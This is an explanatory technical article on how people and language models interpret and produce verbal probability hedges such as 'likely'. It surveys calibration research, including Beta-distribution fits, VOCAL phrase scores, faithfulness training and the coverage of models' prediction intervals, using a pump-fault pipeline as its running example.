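Publishing a scale that defines hedges does not make readers use it. Wintle and colleagues showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" deteriorate. Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers had in mind. One group saw only the words, while the others could also get the official probability range in one of three ways.

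Wintle and colleagues scored each answer by dividing the overlap between the reader's range and the official range by the total span of the two. ICD 203 defines "likely" as 55–80%. If a reader takes it to mean 60–90%, which is NATO's range for the word, the overlap runs from 60 to 80 and the total span from 55 to 90, so the score is 20/35, or 57%.

| What readers saw | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
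|---|---|---|
| The word only | 32% | 59% |
| The word and a link to the scale | 39% | 64% |
| The word, with its range on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| The word, with its range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only 47% of the people with a link opened it, and they did so for an average of two of the eight sentences. The overlap scores are somewhat too low, because readers also lose points for giving a narrower range than the official one. Mandel and Irwin note that someone who answers 45–55% for an official range of 40–60% would score only 50%. The shares of best estimates that fall inside the official range don't have this problem, and they show the same pattern.

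Mandel and Irwin tested the NATO scale on 1,202 people in the United States and Canada. Participants read a forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or, in another version, die. They saw the scale at the start and could reopen it before answering, but it did not stay on screen. Among those who had seen the full scale, 40% of best estimates fell inside the official range when the forecast gave only the probability word. The share was 69% when the forecast gave the numerical range, with or without the word.

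In the group that saw only words, the median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%, largely because 23% of the group answered exactly 50, compared with 3% of those who saw only numbers. Mandel and Irwin suspect that many of these people meant "I don't know". About 11% of the words-only group gave roughly 50 as their lowest, highest and best estimates, which suggests that they did not connect the word with a number. When the researchers excluded everyone who answered between 49 and 51, the medians for both words moved into the official ranges.

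The average reading of a hedge depends heavily on the survey. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, the mean best estimate for "likely" was 73% in the intelligence sentences and 75% when the word stood alone. They contrast this with an earlier study by David Budescu and colleagues, in which readers of sentences from climate reports put "likely" at 54% on average, below the IPCC's minimum of 66%. Readings of negative words also varied more than readings of positive ones. The standard deviation of the best estimates was 20.7 points for "unlikely" and 13.0 for "likely".

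### A hedge as a distribution

A conversion table with one number per hedge discards the variation among readers. Suppose 30% of readers take "possible" to mean 5% and the other 70% take it to mean 50%. The average is 36.5%, which none of them chose. The table also can't distinguish "maybe" from "exactly even odds" if both average 50%, even though readers' answers vary much more for "maybe".

The Beta distribution can represent both the average and the spread. It is a family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1, with two positive parameters, α and β, and the density

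f(p) = p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the area under the curve 1. The mean is m = α/(α + β) and the variance is v = m(1 − m)/(α + β + 1). If α and β are equal, the curve is symmetrical around 0.5, and larger values make it narrower.

One can fit a Beta distribution by setting its mean and variance equal to those of the survey answers and solving for α and β. Suppose four readers take "likely" to mean 50–70%, 60–80%, 70–90% and 80–100%, and each considers all values in their range equally plausible.

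- The midpoints are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, so the mean is 0.75.
- The variance of the midpoints is 0.0125. This is the disagreement between readers.
- A range of width 0.2 has a variance of 0.2²/12 = 0.0033. This is the vagueness within each reader's answer.
- The total variance is 0.0158, so α + β = 0.75 × 0.25/0.0158 − 1 = 10.8.
- Therefore α = 0.75 × 10.8 = 8.1 and β = 0.25 × 10.8 = 2.7.

About 13% of this Beta(8.1, 2.7) distribution lies below 0.6, 77% between 0.6 and 0.9, and 10% above 0.9, which is close to the 12.5%, 75% and 12.5% from the readers' own answers. The extra detail can matter for a decision. If the plant stops the pump when the probability of a fault reaches 0.7, it would stop the pump based on the average of 0.75, but the first reader, whose midpoint is 0.6, would let it run.

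The width of this distribution is easy to misinterpret because statisticians also use Beta distributions to describe evidence about an unknown frequency. Someone who starts with no preference among frequencies and then finds seven faulty pumps and two sound ones gets Beta(8, 3), which has almost the same shape as the curve for "likely". More inspections narrow that curve, but the curve for "likely" records disagreement about a word, so it would stay as wide if a thousand more readers disagreed in the same way as the first four. It would also be the same whether the model had a year of sensor data or a single line of the log. A pipeline that gave "likely" little weight because its curve is wide would be treating an ambiguous word as weak evidence about the pump.

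Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, fitted such distributions to two surveys, one of 142 radiologists and one of 123 people, mostly undergraduates. The radiologists differed sharply over "possibly". For example, 4.9% put it at 0–5%, 17.6% at 10–25% and 16.9% at 25–75%.

The usual method of calculating calibration error puts each answer in one confidence group. Wang, Lam and colleagues divide each answer among the groups according to how much of its hedge's distribution falls in each. In the four-reader example, an answer with the hedge "likely" would count 13% towards a group below 0.6, 77% towards a group from 0.6 to 0.9, and 10% towards a group above 0.9. Dividing answers this way makes the calibration curve much less sensitive to the number of groups.

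One method for improving calibration replaces one hedge with another, because no English phrase corresponds to a slightly altered Beta distribution. When it was applied to chest X-ray reports, using CT scans of the same patients for comparison, the suggested change for edema (excess fluid) was to write "may" instead of "present" or "likely".

One test of whether human readings suit the hedges of language models had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answer science questions and choose a hedge for each answer. When the hedges and their probability distributions came from a survey of people, the models' calibration errors were 0.20, 0.19 and 0.22, respectively. When both came from GPT-4o, the errors were 0.11, 0.09 and 0.13. The two lists contained different hedges, so the distributions may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a table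 built from human readings fits a model.

### How language models read hedges

The reader may also be a language model, if a pipeline uses one to turn another model's words into numbers. Early models were poor at this. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* reported that probability words had very little influence on GPT-2 and RoBERTa until the researchers trained them on the task.

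By 2024, the larger models had caught up with people at interpreting some hedged statements. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested 94 people and ten models on sentences in which a named person believes something is, for instance, "likely" or "unlikely". Participants and models estimated the probability from that person's point of view. On the first set of statements, which concerned things no reader could know, such as whether someone's boss has two pets, seven of the ten models matched the typical human answers better than individual people did on average.

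The second set consisted of true and false statements of general knowledge, and the models' own views of the statements affected how they interpreted the hedges. Six of the better models gave the same hedges a number 7.0 points lower on average when the statement was false, a much larger difference than people showed. For "possible", Belem and colleagues reported a gap of 49.5 points. They saw the same tendency when they asked ChatGPT to write headlines. It wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans are the main driver of climate change when the text said they found this "probable", but for a text about vaccines and autism with the same structure and hedge, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link".

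This bias can make a pipeline count one model's estimate twice. Suppose a model has seen the sensor data and gives a fault in pump 4 a low probability. Asked to convert "a fault in pump 4 is likely" into a number, it returns 0.60, whereas surveyed readers would give 0.75. If the pipeline then pools the 0.60 with the model's own estimate, the model's low estimate reduces the result twice. The pipeline can avoid this by using a fixed table or by having the model convert the word without seeing the claim.

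Other studies compared models with people directly. *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases* (Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues, 2024) tested 23 phrases in investment and medical advice. According to Belem and colleagues, GPT-4 differed from people about as much as people differed from each other, or less. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024; since published in *npj Complexity*) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed with people on some English expressions but not others. The models also diverged from people when prompts used gendered roles or Chinese contexts. USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026) puts "likely" at 80% for chatbots and 65% for people. That 15-point gap is smaller than the 21-point gap between the human averages of 54% and 75% in the surveys above, so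 the choice of human benchmark matters as much as the choice between people and models.

Petridis and colleagues covered the widest range of models, testing 19, from small open ones such as Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model rated 11 expressions ten times each on a scale from 0 to 100, with no surrounding statement whose content could influence the rating. The prompt defined 0 as "will definitely not happen" because some models had reversed the scale in early trials.

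On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as the people in Mosteller and Youtz's synthesis, and gave almost the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and about 37 among people. The models also gave somewhat higher numbers than people to the other expressions, both positive and negative. This gap was about 2 points larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but Petridis and colleagues consider that difference only suggestive.

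They also added the average numbers for each pair of opposites, which should total 100. If "likely" is 80, for example, "unlikely" should be 20.

| Pair | Sum for models | Sum for people |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible and certain | 99.9 | 98 |
| Very unlikely and very likely | 95.7 | 93 |
| Improbable and probable | 91.3 | 84 |
| Unlikely and likely | 95.7 | 85 |

When the probabilities for opposite terms such as "likely" and "unlikely" sum to less than 100%, the converted probability depends on the wording. Suppose a table gives "likely" 70% and "unlikely" 15%, a sum of 85%, as it is for people. "A fault is unlikely" then converts to a 15% probability of a fault. "It is likely that there is no fault" converts to 30%, although the two sentences seem to mean the same thing. With the models' own numbers, the two results would differ by about 4 percentage points.

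In a second condition, the models had to explain each number. Most became more consistent with themselves but differed more from each other. A few made strange mistakes. GPT-5.4 nano gave "impossible" a probability of 90% in at least one trial. When gpt-oss-20b had to rate "almost certain", it sometimes estimated how likely the prompt's wording was to occur in ordinary text, and answered 1%.

### From number to word and back

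A model could read hedges much as people do and still use them inconsistently when it writes. Petridis and colleagues tested this by giving each model a number between 0 and 100 and asking for a word or phrase that described it. In a separate query, they gave the model that word or phrase and asked for a number. If the model turned 43 into "somewhat unlikely" and that phrase into 35, the error was 8. Over 150 trials per model, the average error ranged from 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 to 27.7 for Llama3-8B.

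The baseline for these errors is 25 points, the average error of a model that ignored its input and always answered 50, since the original numbers were spread evenly over the scale. A model with an average error above 25 therefore did worse than it would have by always answering 50.

Even a perfectly consistent model makes some error if it uses only a few words. If it can return k different numbers, spaced as well as possible, each number covers a stretch of the scale 100/k wide. The original number is on average a quarter of that width from the centre of its stretch, so the smallest possible average error is 25/k, or 2.5 for ten different numbers.

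The last baseline is chance. For each model, Petridis and colleagues randomly re-paired the original and returned numbers 5,000 times. The table's final column gives the share of these shuffles with an error as low as that of the real pairs.

| Model | Different numbers returned | Smallest possible error | Actual error | Share of shuffles as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 | Below 0.0001 |
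| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 | Below 0.0001 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 | Below 0.0001 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 | Below 0.0001 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 | Below 0.0001 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 | 0.10 |
| Llama3-8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 | 0.009 |

GPT-5.4 had a slightly larger error than GPT-5.5 but came closer to the lowest error its smaller vocabulary allowed. GPT-5.4 nano did worse than always answering 50, even though its answers depended on the input. Its answers were spread over the whole scale, so they could be off by far more than 50 points. Mistral-7B's answers were indistinguishable from chance in the test.

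Larger models were generally more consistent than smaller ones of the same family. Gemma4 26B had an error of 7.6, compared with 20.7 for Gemma4 8B. Using the cheapest available model to convert hedges may therefore not be worth the savings. GPT-5.4 nano chose its words about as consistently as many of the other models, but its errors came mainly from turning words back into numbers, which is the step a converter performs.

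A small round-trip error shows only that a model converts numbers to words and back consistently. GPT-5.5 could convert a number to "possible" and recover the same number every time, and readers could still take the word to mean a different probability. The test also supplied the numbers, so it does not show whether a model that writes "likely" about a pump had any particular probability to express.

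## How often a model is right when it uses a given hedge

When a model writes that a fault in pump 4 is "likely", the plant's operator needs to know how often the model is right when it calls a fault likely. That frequency is the hedge's observed accuracy, which may differ from the roughly 75% that readers take "likely" to mean.

The difference between a hedge's perceived probability and how often the model is right when it uses that hedge matters when a pipeline combines the hedge with other evidence. Suppose half the pumps in the record were faulty, and a second, independent source also reports a fault and has been right nine times in ten. If the pipeline converts "likely" to its perceived probability of 0.75, the odds of a fault are 3 × 9 = 27 to 1, a probability of 0.964. But if faults followed only 55 of the model's last 100 "likely" warnings, the odds are (55/45) × 9 = 11 to 1, or 0.917.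 If faults followed only 40 of them, the odds are 6 to 1, or 0.857. That is lower than the 0.9 given by the second source alone, so "likely" is then evidence against a fault.

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, argue that a model's hedges don't have to match human usage as long as its accuracy with each hedge stays consistent. If a model's answers with "perhaps" are known to be right 95% of the time, a pipeline can assign those answers a confidence of 0.95.

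### Counting right answers

The simplest way to find a hedge's observed accuracy is to give the model questions with known answers, collect the answers that contain the hedge, and calculate the share that are right. For a yes-or-no event, "a fault is likely" and "it is likely that there is no fault" need separate counts, because the model may be right more often with one than with the other.

Accuracy estimates based on few answers are unreliable. If a model was right in 7 of 10 answers that used "likely", a 95% confidence interval for the hedge's long-run accuracy is about 40% to 89%. If it was right in 70 of 100, the interval is about 60% to 78%.

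Liu, Zong and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B, on seven datasets covering school maths, medicine, law and general knowledge. They measured how often answers with each hedge were right in one part of a dataset, then used that accuracy as the confidence score for new answers with the same hedge. On new questions from the same dataset, the calibration error averaged 0.08, compared with 0.17 for percentages the models stated themselves. When the accuracies came from a different dataset, the error rose to 0.18. For GPT-4o, however, stated percentages were slightly better calibrated than hedges even within a dataset, with errors of 0.08 and 0.09.

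One reason for the loss is that some datasets are harder. A hedge's accuracy on a dataset correlated with the model's overall accuracy there, at 0.76 on average. A simple correction would adjust for difficulty. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time overall and 80% of the time when it writes "likely". The hedge then raises the odds of a right answer from 1.5 to 4, a factor of 2.7. On harder questions, where the model is right 30% of the time, the same factor would give "likely" an accuracy of 53%.

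This correction would work if each hedge had the same multiplier on every dataset, which would also keep the hedges in the same order. But the rank correlation between datasets averaged only 0.21, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Sampling noise could explain some of this difference, since the analysis included hedges with as few as ten uses, but the correlation was still 0.21 when Liu, Zong and colleagues kept only hedges with at least 100 uses.

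Among those frequent hedges, the accuracy of a single hedge varied across datasets by 24% of its mean, while the accuracies of different hedges within one dataset varied by only 12%. Accuracy thus depended more on the kind of question than on the choice of hedge. A plant that wants to know how often a model is right when it says "likely" in a pump diagnosis should check the model's past pump diagnoses, even if it has a much longer record of the same model answering general questions.

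### VOCAL: fitting a score for every phrase

Counting is awkward when an answer contains several hedges or when most hedges are rare. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced VOCAL, a method that handles both problems by fitting scores for all the phrases at once.

The prompt shows the model a list of hedges and asks for a conversational answer that includes hedges, a list of the hedges it used, and a short final answer. Each hedge i has a score cᵢ between 0 and 1, and an answer's confidence is the average score of its hedges. If "I think" has a score of 0.7 and "likely" has a score of 0.5, an answer with both gets 0.6. Duan and colleagues chose the average because people who hear several probability words tend to average them, but the model's accuracy when it uses two hedges together need not follow the same rule.

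The scores come from minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for one answer with confidence c is

−z ln c − (1 − z) ln(1 − c)

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.6, the loss is 0.51 if the answer is right and 0.92 if it is wrong. For a phrase that always appears alone and is right k times out of n, the total loss is −k ln c − (n − k) ln(1 − c), which is smallest at c = k/n. In that simple case, VOCAL gives the same result as counting.

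For rare phrases, Duan and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the scores of similar phrases together:

γ Σ Wᵢⱼ (cᵢ − cⱼ)²

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty and Wᵢⱼ is the similarity of phrases i and j. The default similarity is the number of three-letter sequences that the phrases share, divided by the number that occur in either. This compares spelling, which is a poor guide to meaning. "Likely" and "unlikely" share four of their six distinct sequences, so their similarity is 0.67. The similarity of "likely" and "very likely" is 0.44 if spaces count as letters, and that of "likely" and "probable" is 0. The penalty therefore pulls "likely" more strongly towards "unlikely" than towards "probable".

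Duan and colleagues fitted the scores on 300 questions from each dataset and tested them on 1,000 others. Their baseline was a table of 115 phrases with probabilities from surveys of people. For GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than chance, and VOCAL raised it to about 0.6. Reversing the baseline's ranking would have given 0.59, so most of the gain could come from learning that confident phrases tended to go with wrong answers on this dataset.

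Results on other datasets were better. On a harder version of the maths problems, VOCAL reached 0.715 for DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with 0.567 for the better of two scores based on token probabilities. On science questions, it reached 0.717 for Qwen2.5-72B, at least as good as methods that sampled five answers. VOCAL needs only one answer once the table is fitted.

Duan and colleagues also fitted the table on one model's answers to the science questions and tested it on another's. The AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.72, so models seem to use hedges in somewhat similar ways. The test used only science questions, though, and the kind of question made a large difference in the counts by Liu, Zong and colleagues.

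### How much data stands behind a fitted score?

The title of the VOCAL paper refers to the table fitted for GPT-4o on the science questions. Some of its scores are surprising:

| Phrase | Human table | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| Almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| Sure | 0.830 | 0.839 |
| Likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |
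| Reasonable to assume | 0.605 | 0.355 |

Taken literally, a score of 0.000 means that GPT-4o is always wrong when it writes "likely". A right answer with "likely" as its only hedge would make the loss infinite, so the fit could produce this score only if the data contained no such answer. That is possible if the phrase occurred once or twice. The table has 23 phrases fitted on 300 questions, an average of about 13 questions per phrase if each answer had one hedge. Some phrases would be rarer than that, but Duan and colleagues do not give the counts.

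The repeated values are another reason to doubt that the scores are success rates. Eight phrases score exactly 0.355, including "very likely", "because", "can" and "closely tied", and some of these are not hedges. "Confident" scores 0.839 but "I'm confident" scores 0.645. Every score in the table is also a multiple of 1/31. For example, 0.355 is 11/31 and 0.839 is 26/31. Success rates calculated separately for each phrase would be unlikely to all have the same denominator. The pattern would arise if someone rounded the fitted scores and then rescaled them so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. Duan and colleagues rescale scores this way before calculating calibration error, and may have done so here. If so, the 0.000 for "likely" means only that it had the lowest score in the table.

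The tables for GPT-3.5 are just as erratic. On medical exam questions, "likely" gets 0.997 and "highly likely" 0.008, while "would suspect" gets 0.998 and "suspect" 0.001. "Not completely confident" gets 0.003 on the medical questions and 0.760 on the science questions. "Most likely" gets 1.000 on the medical questions, but these exams often ask for the "most likely" cause, so the model may be repeating the question's wording rather than hedging.

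The AUROC results are more trustworthy than the individual scores because they come from 1,000 new questions per dataset. They support the claim that a table fitted to a model can rank its answers better than a human table, but they don't show that GPT-4o's "very likely" means "uncertain". More training data would probably help, since the AUROC rose from about 0.52 with 100 training questions to 0.60 with 500.

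A hedge that appears in only a few answers can get an extreme accuracy score. Adding some imaginary answers of average accuracy to each hedge's count makes its score less extreme. For example, if a model is right 80% of the time overall but was wrong both times it said "likely", adding ten average answers gives "likely" a score of (0 + 8)/(2 + 10) = 0.67 instead of 0.

### Mappers that read whole sentences

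A table of phrases can't easily handle a sentence such as "I'm fairly sure it was 1962, though I may be mixing it up with the sequel." A mapper is a model that reads the whole sentence and returns a number. The meaning of that number depends on the labels used in training.

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) trained a mapper on human ratings. Four language models wrote answers at five levels of confidence, from "high" to "completely uncertain", and paid workers rated 10,000 of these sentences from 0 to 100. The mapper is a small language model that runs locally at almost no cost. Its predictions were typically about 7 points from the average human rating, while GPT-5's were about 14 points away when it was asked directly.

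This figure probably understates the mapper's error for ordinary readers. Tao and colleagues discarded every rating more than one standard deviation from the average for its confidence level, which left 12,762 of 50,000. This removed most of the disagreement between readers before they tested the mapper on sentences with at least three remaining ratings. They acknowledge that 30% and 70% could both be reasonable readings of a sentence like "I believe the answer is apple".

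Since the labels are human ratings, the mapper predicts perceived probability. Tao and colleagues used it to compare how confident models sounded with how often they were right. The table shows their results on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, with a plain prompt and with one with an instruction to hedge when uncertain.

| Model | ECE, plain | ECE, hedging | AUROC, plain | AUROC, hedging |
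|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The mapper predicts readers' judgements well, but for GPT-5 its numbers differed from the model's accuracy by an average of 47 percentage points, so a pipeline that used them as probabilities would make a large error. An instruction to hedge cut Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error by almost two thirds, so a record collected under one prompt may be useless under another. The high AUROC values may be partly due to refusals, because Tao and colleagues counted "I don't know" as zero confidence.

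Getting from perceived probability to observed accuracy requires comparing the mapper's output with outcomes. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) do this in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*. Three language models each rate three times how confident an answer sounds. A two-parameter curve, fitted on 30% of a dataset, converts the average rating into a probability that the answer is right. Another model then rewrites the answer with hedges that readers should associate with that probability.

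Across five open models, rewriting the answers lowered calibration error by 38–43% when the curve came from the same dataset and by 12–47% when it came from a different one. The curve sometimes transferred well because the models were overconfident on both datasets. A curve from questions on which a model is overconfident would worsen its calibration on questions where it is underconfident. For pooling, the probability from before the rewriting step is more useful than the rewritten answer, whose words would have to be interpreted again.

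A curve with two parameters needs far less data than a table with a separate score for each of 23 phrases. But a rising curve keeps the order of the ratings, so, unlike the table, it can't correct a model whose "very likely" answers are right less often than its "likely" ones. The curve is probably the safer choice with a few hundred past cases, but the table can become worthwhile with thousands.

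### Hedges and sampling agreement

Other research measures whether a model's hedges match its own uncertainty, whether or not the model is right. In 2024, Gal Yona, Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva proposed a measure of this match called faithfulness. They compared each claim's decisiveness D (how confident it sounds) with C, the share of other sampled answers that do not contradict it. An answer's faithfulness is 1 minus the average of |D − C| over its claims. If "it was probably Elmo" has a decisiveness of 0.7 and 40% of the samples do not contradict it, the faithfulness is 0.7.

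To score a whole model, they group answers by C and average over the groups, so that the many answers with high agreement do not dominate. A model that always sounds certain has D = 1, so its faithfulness on each answer equals C, and its average over groups from 0 to 1 is about 0.5. Yona and colleagues found that even strong models often sounded confident when their samples disagreed, and that asking them to hedge helped only a little, as recounted in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025).

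Decisiveness depends on how people read the words, so a model with an unusual but consistent vocabulary would also score badly. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested for this possibility. For 13 models and 11 datasets, they calculated the average sampling agreement of the sentences in which a model used each hedge. Sentences without a hedge counted as one more category. They then used seven measures to see how stable these averages were:

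| Measure | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error on new questions, same dataset | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Average error on a different dataset | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Variation of one hedge across datasets | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Variation among hedges within a dataset | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Rank correlation between datasets | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
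| Correlation with accuracy on each dataset | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Correlation with faithfulness on each dataset | −0.21 | −0.49 | −0.11 | 0.30 |

The two variation measures are standard deviations divided by the mean. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks stable on the first three rows, but this may be because its hedges all went with nearly the same level of agreement, as the fourth row shows. If every hedge means about the same thing, a table of hedges will transfer well but give the reader almost no information.

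The high rank correlations depend largely on the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it stayed at about 0.78 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. For many models, the presence of a hedge may be more reliable information than the choice of hedge. A prompt that told models to reflect on their own uncertainty made the hedges harder to tell apart in all four models tested with it.

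These averages can't replace a count of right answers, because they measure agreement rather than accuracy. But they have the same weakness as the accuracy counts by Liu, Zong and colleagues. In both studies, a hedge's value stayed fairly consistent across similar questions but was less consistent across different ones.

### Training models to hedge faithfully

One way to make a model's hedges consistent is to teach it a fixed scale. Eikema and colleagues did this with three open models. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 factual questions, measured how much each answer agreed with the others, and added the hedge for that level of agreement. "Likely", for example, stood for 55–70% and "very likely" for 80–90%. They then fine-tuned each model on its own hedged answers, so the training needed no information about which answers were right.

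The faithfulness of OLMo2 13B rose from 0.52 to 0.78, and reached almost the same level on two other sets of factual questions. Its accuracy fell slightly, from 23.6% to 21.9%. A version that predicted a number instead of a word reached a faithfulness of 0.81, so the model learned the task about as well with words as with numbers. Eikema and colleagues warn that such a model can still be confidently wrong.

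Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, use reinforcement learning instead. The model writes a confidence score after every sentence and earns a reward when the scores match its sampling agreement. It also predicts what share of its scores will match. If it predicts P and the actual share is A, the method calculates

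Z = 1 − (P − A)²

For responses with above-average faithfulness, it multiplies the faithfulness part of the training signal by 1 + Z. If the prediction is 0.9 and the actual share is 0.6, Z is 0.91 and the multiplier is 1.91. So responses that are faithful and accurately self-assessed count the most. A second model then converts the scores into hedges.

Qwen3-8B's average score over ten datasets on a revised version of the faithfulness measure rose from 0.54 to 0.83. Eikema and colleagues' fine-tuning method reached 0.67, and ordinary reinforcement learning reached 0.51. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 scored 0.61, even with a prompt designed to make them more faithful.

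A more faithful model's confidence does not always predict better whether its answers are right. Llama 3.1 8B reached a faithfulness of 0.84 with the new method and 0.77 with ordinary reinforcement learning. But its sampling agreement was a worse predictor of whether its answers were right with the new method, with a Brier score of 0.26 compared with 0.20 (lower is better). An overseer who wanted to predict errors might therefore prefer the less faithful model.

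Tao and colleagues found the same limit when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to choose hedges according to the spread of its sampled answers. On ordinary search-engine questions, the AUROC of the model's hedges rose from 0.50 to 0.73 and their calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.28. On the difficult questions in SimpleQA, the calibration error fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. The sampling-based score used as the training target had an error of 0.49 on those questions, so a model that matched it perfectly would still have been badly overconfident.

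Faithful training would make "likely" mean that between 55% and 70% of the model's sampled answers agree that the pump has a fault. The operator would still have to check how often the pump really had a fault when that share of answers agreed, but the word would at least mean the same thing each time the model used it.

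## Interval estimates and probability ranges

The third model in the pump example gives a 90% prediction interval of 60 to 70 °C for the bearing temperature, instead of a word or a probability of a fault. Whoever combines the reports has to turn this interval into a probability that the bearing will exceed 85 °C. That probability depends on how often the model's 90% intervals contain the true value, and on how far off the model tends to be when they don't.

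### Asking for an interval

The most direct method is to ask for the endpoints. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) had language models forecast quantities in the news, such as the 2025 shortfall in the silver supply, and give a lower bound, a median and an upper bound for each. GPT-5.4's intervals contained the true value 75.3% of the time when the prompt specified a 90% confidence level, and 68.2% of the time when it specified no level. Treating an interval without a stated level as a 90% interval would therefore be a mistake.

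Another option is to ask for a whole distribution, as *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) did with six models. The models' distributions were about as informative as five real observations, and a model's confidence was only weakly related to its accuracy.

One can also fix the range and ask for the probability that the true value falls inside it, which is a yes-or-no event. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models reported an average confidence of 80.5% that their answers were within 20 years of the truth, and 92.0% of the answers were. The models were underconfident here, but they are usually overconfident when they choose the endpoints. If a plant's operators only need to know whether the temperature will pass 85 °C, they could ask for that probability.

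### Coverage, width and the Winkler score

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. It is easy to get high coverage with useless intervals, such as 0 to 1,000 °C, so a fair score must also count width. The Winkler interval score does both:

S = (U − L) + (2/α) × d

Here L and U are the endpoints, α is 1 minus the nominal level, and d is the distance from the true value to the nearest endpoint, or 0 if the value is inside the interval. Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each degree outside the interval adds 20 points to the score. The interval from 60 to 70 °C scores 10 if the temperature is 68 °C, but 10 + 20 × 3 = 70 if it is 73 °C. A wider interval from 55 to 80 °C scores 25 in both cases.

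Raising the upper end by one degree adds 1 point to the score, but reduces the penalty by about 20 points whenever the temperature is above the interval. These effects balance when that happens 5% of the time. The model therefore gets its lowest expected score by honestly reporting an interval with 5% of its probability above it and 5% below it.

The score is in the units of the question, so a forecast in millions would outweigh one in single digits. Qin and Andriushchenko avoid this by taking logarithms of the endpoints and the true value before computing the score.

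### How often the intervals contain the truth

Language models' intervals are usually too narrow. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki et al., 2025) tested three small models on FermiEval, a set of order-of-magnitude questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic et al., 2026) asked eleven models for population statistics, such as the percentage of people in Germany who are extremely conscientious. Qin and Andriushchenko gave eleven models 1,000 forecasting questions and a tool for searching news articles.

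| Test | Nominal level | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues, orders of magnitude | 99% | 65% on average |
| Hobor and colleagues, population statistics | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko, news forecasts | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% |

More capable models generally achieve better coverage. In the tests by Hobor and colleagues, coverage was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The evidence on reasoning effort is mixed. Hobor and colleagues found that more effort widened the intervals but did not consistently improve coverage. On the news forecasts, more effort raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% and made little difference to GPT-5.1's.

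Coverage also depends on the question. In the news forecasts, most models' intervals contained more than 80% of true values between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. Coverage was about 86% when a model searched for news once and 65% when it searched five times, probably because models searched more on hard questions. Models also gave wider intervals when their estimates were less accurate, so the width is some indication of accuracy even though the nominal level is wrong.

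### Why the intervals are too narrow

Epstein and colleagues call their explanation the "perception tunnel". They assume that a model's knowledge implies a distribution F over the possible answers, but that each response draws on only a slice of it. The slice holds a fixed share β of the probability, and its position varies at random between responses. For a 90% interval, the model gives the slice's 5th and 95th percentiles as if they were F's.

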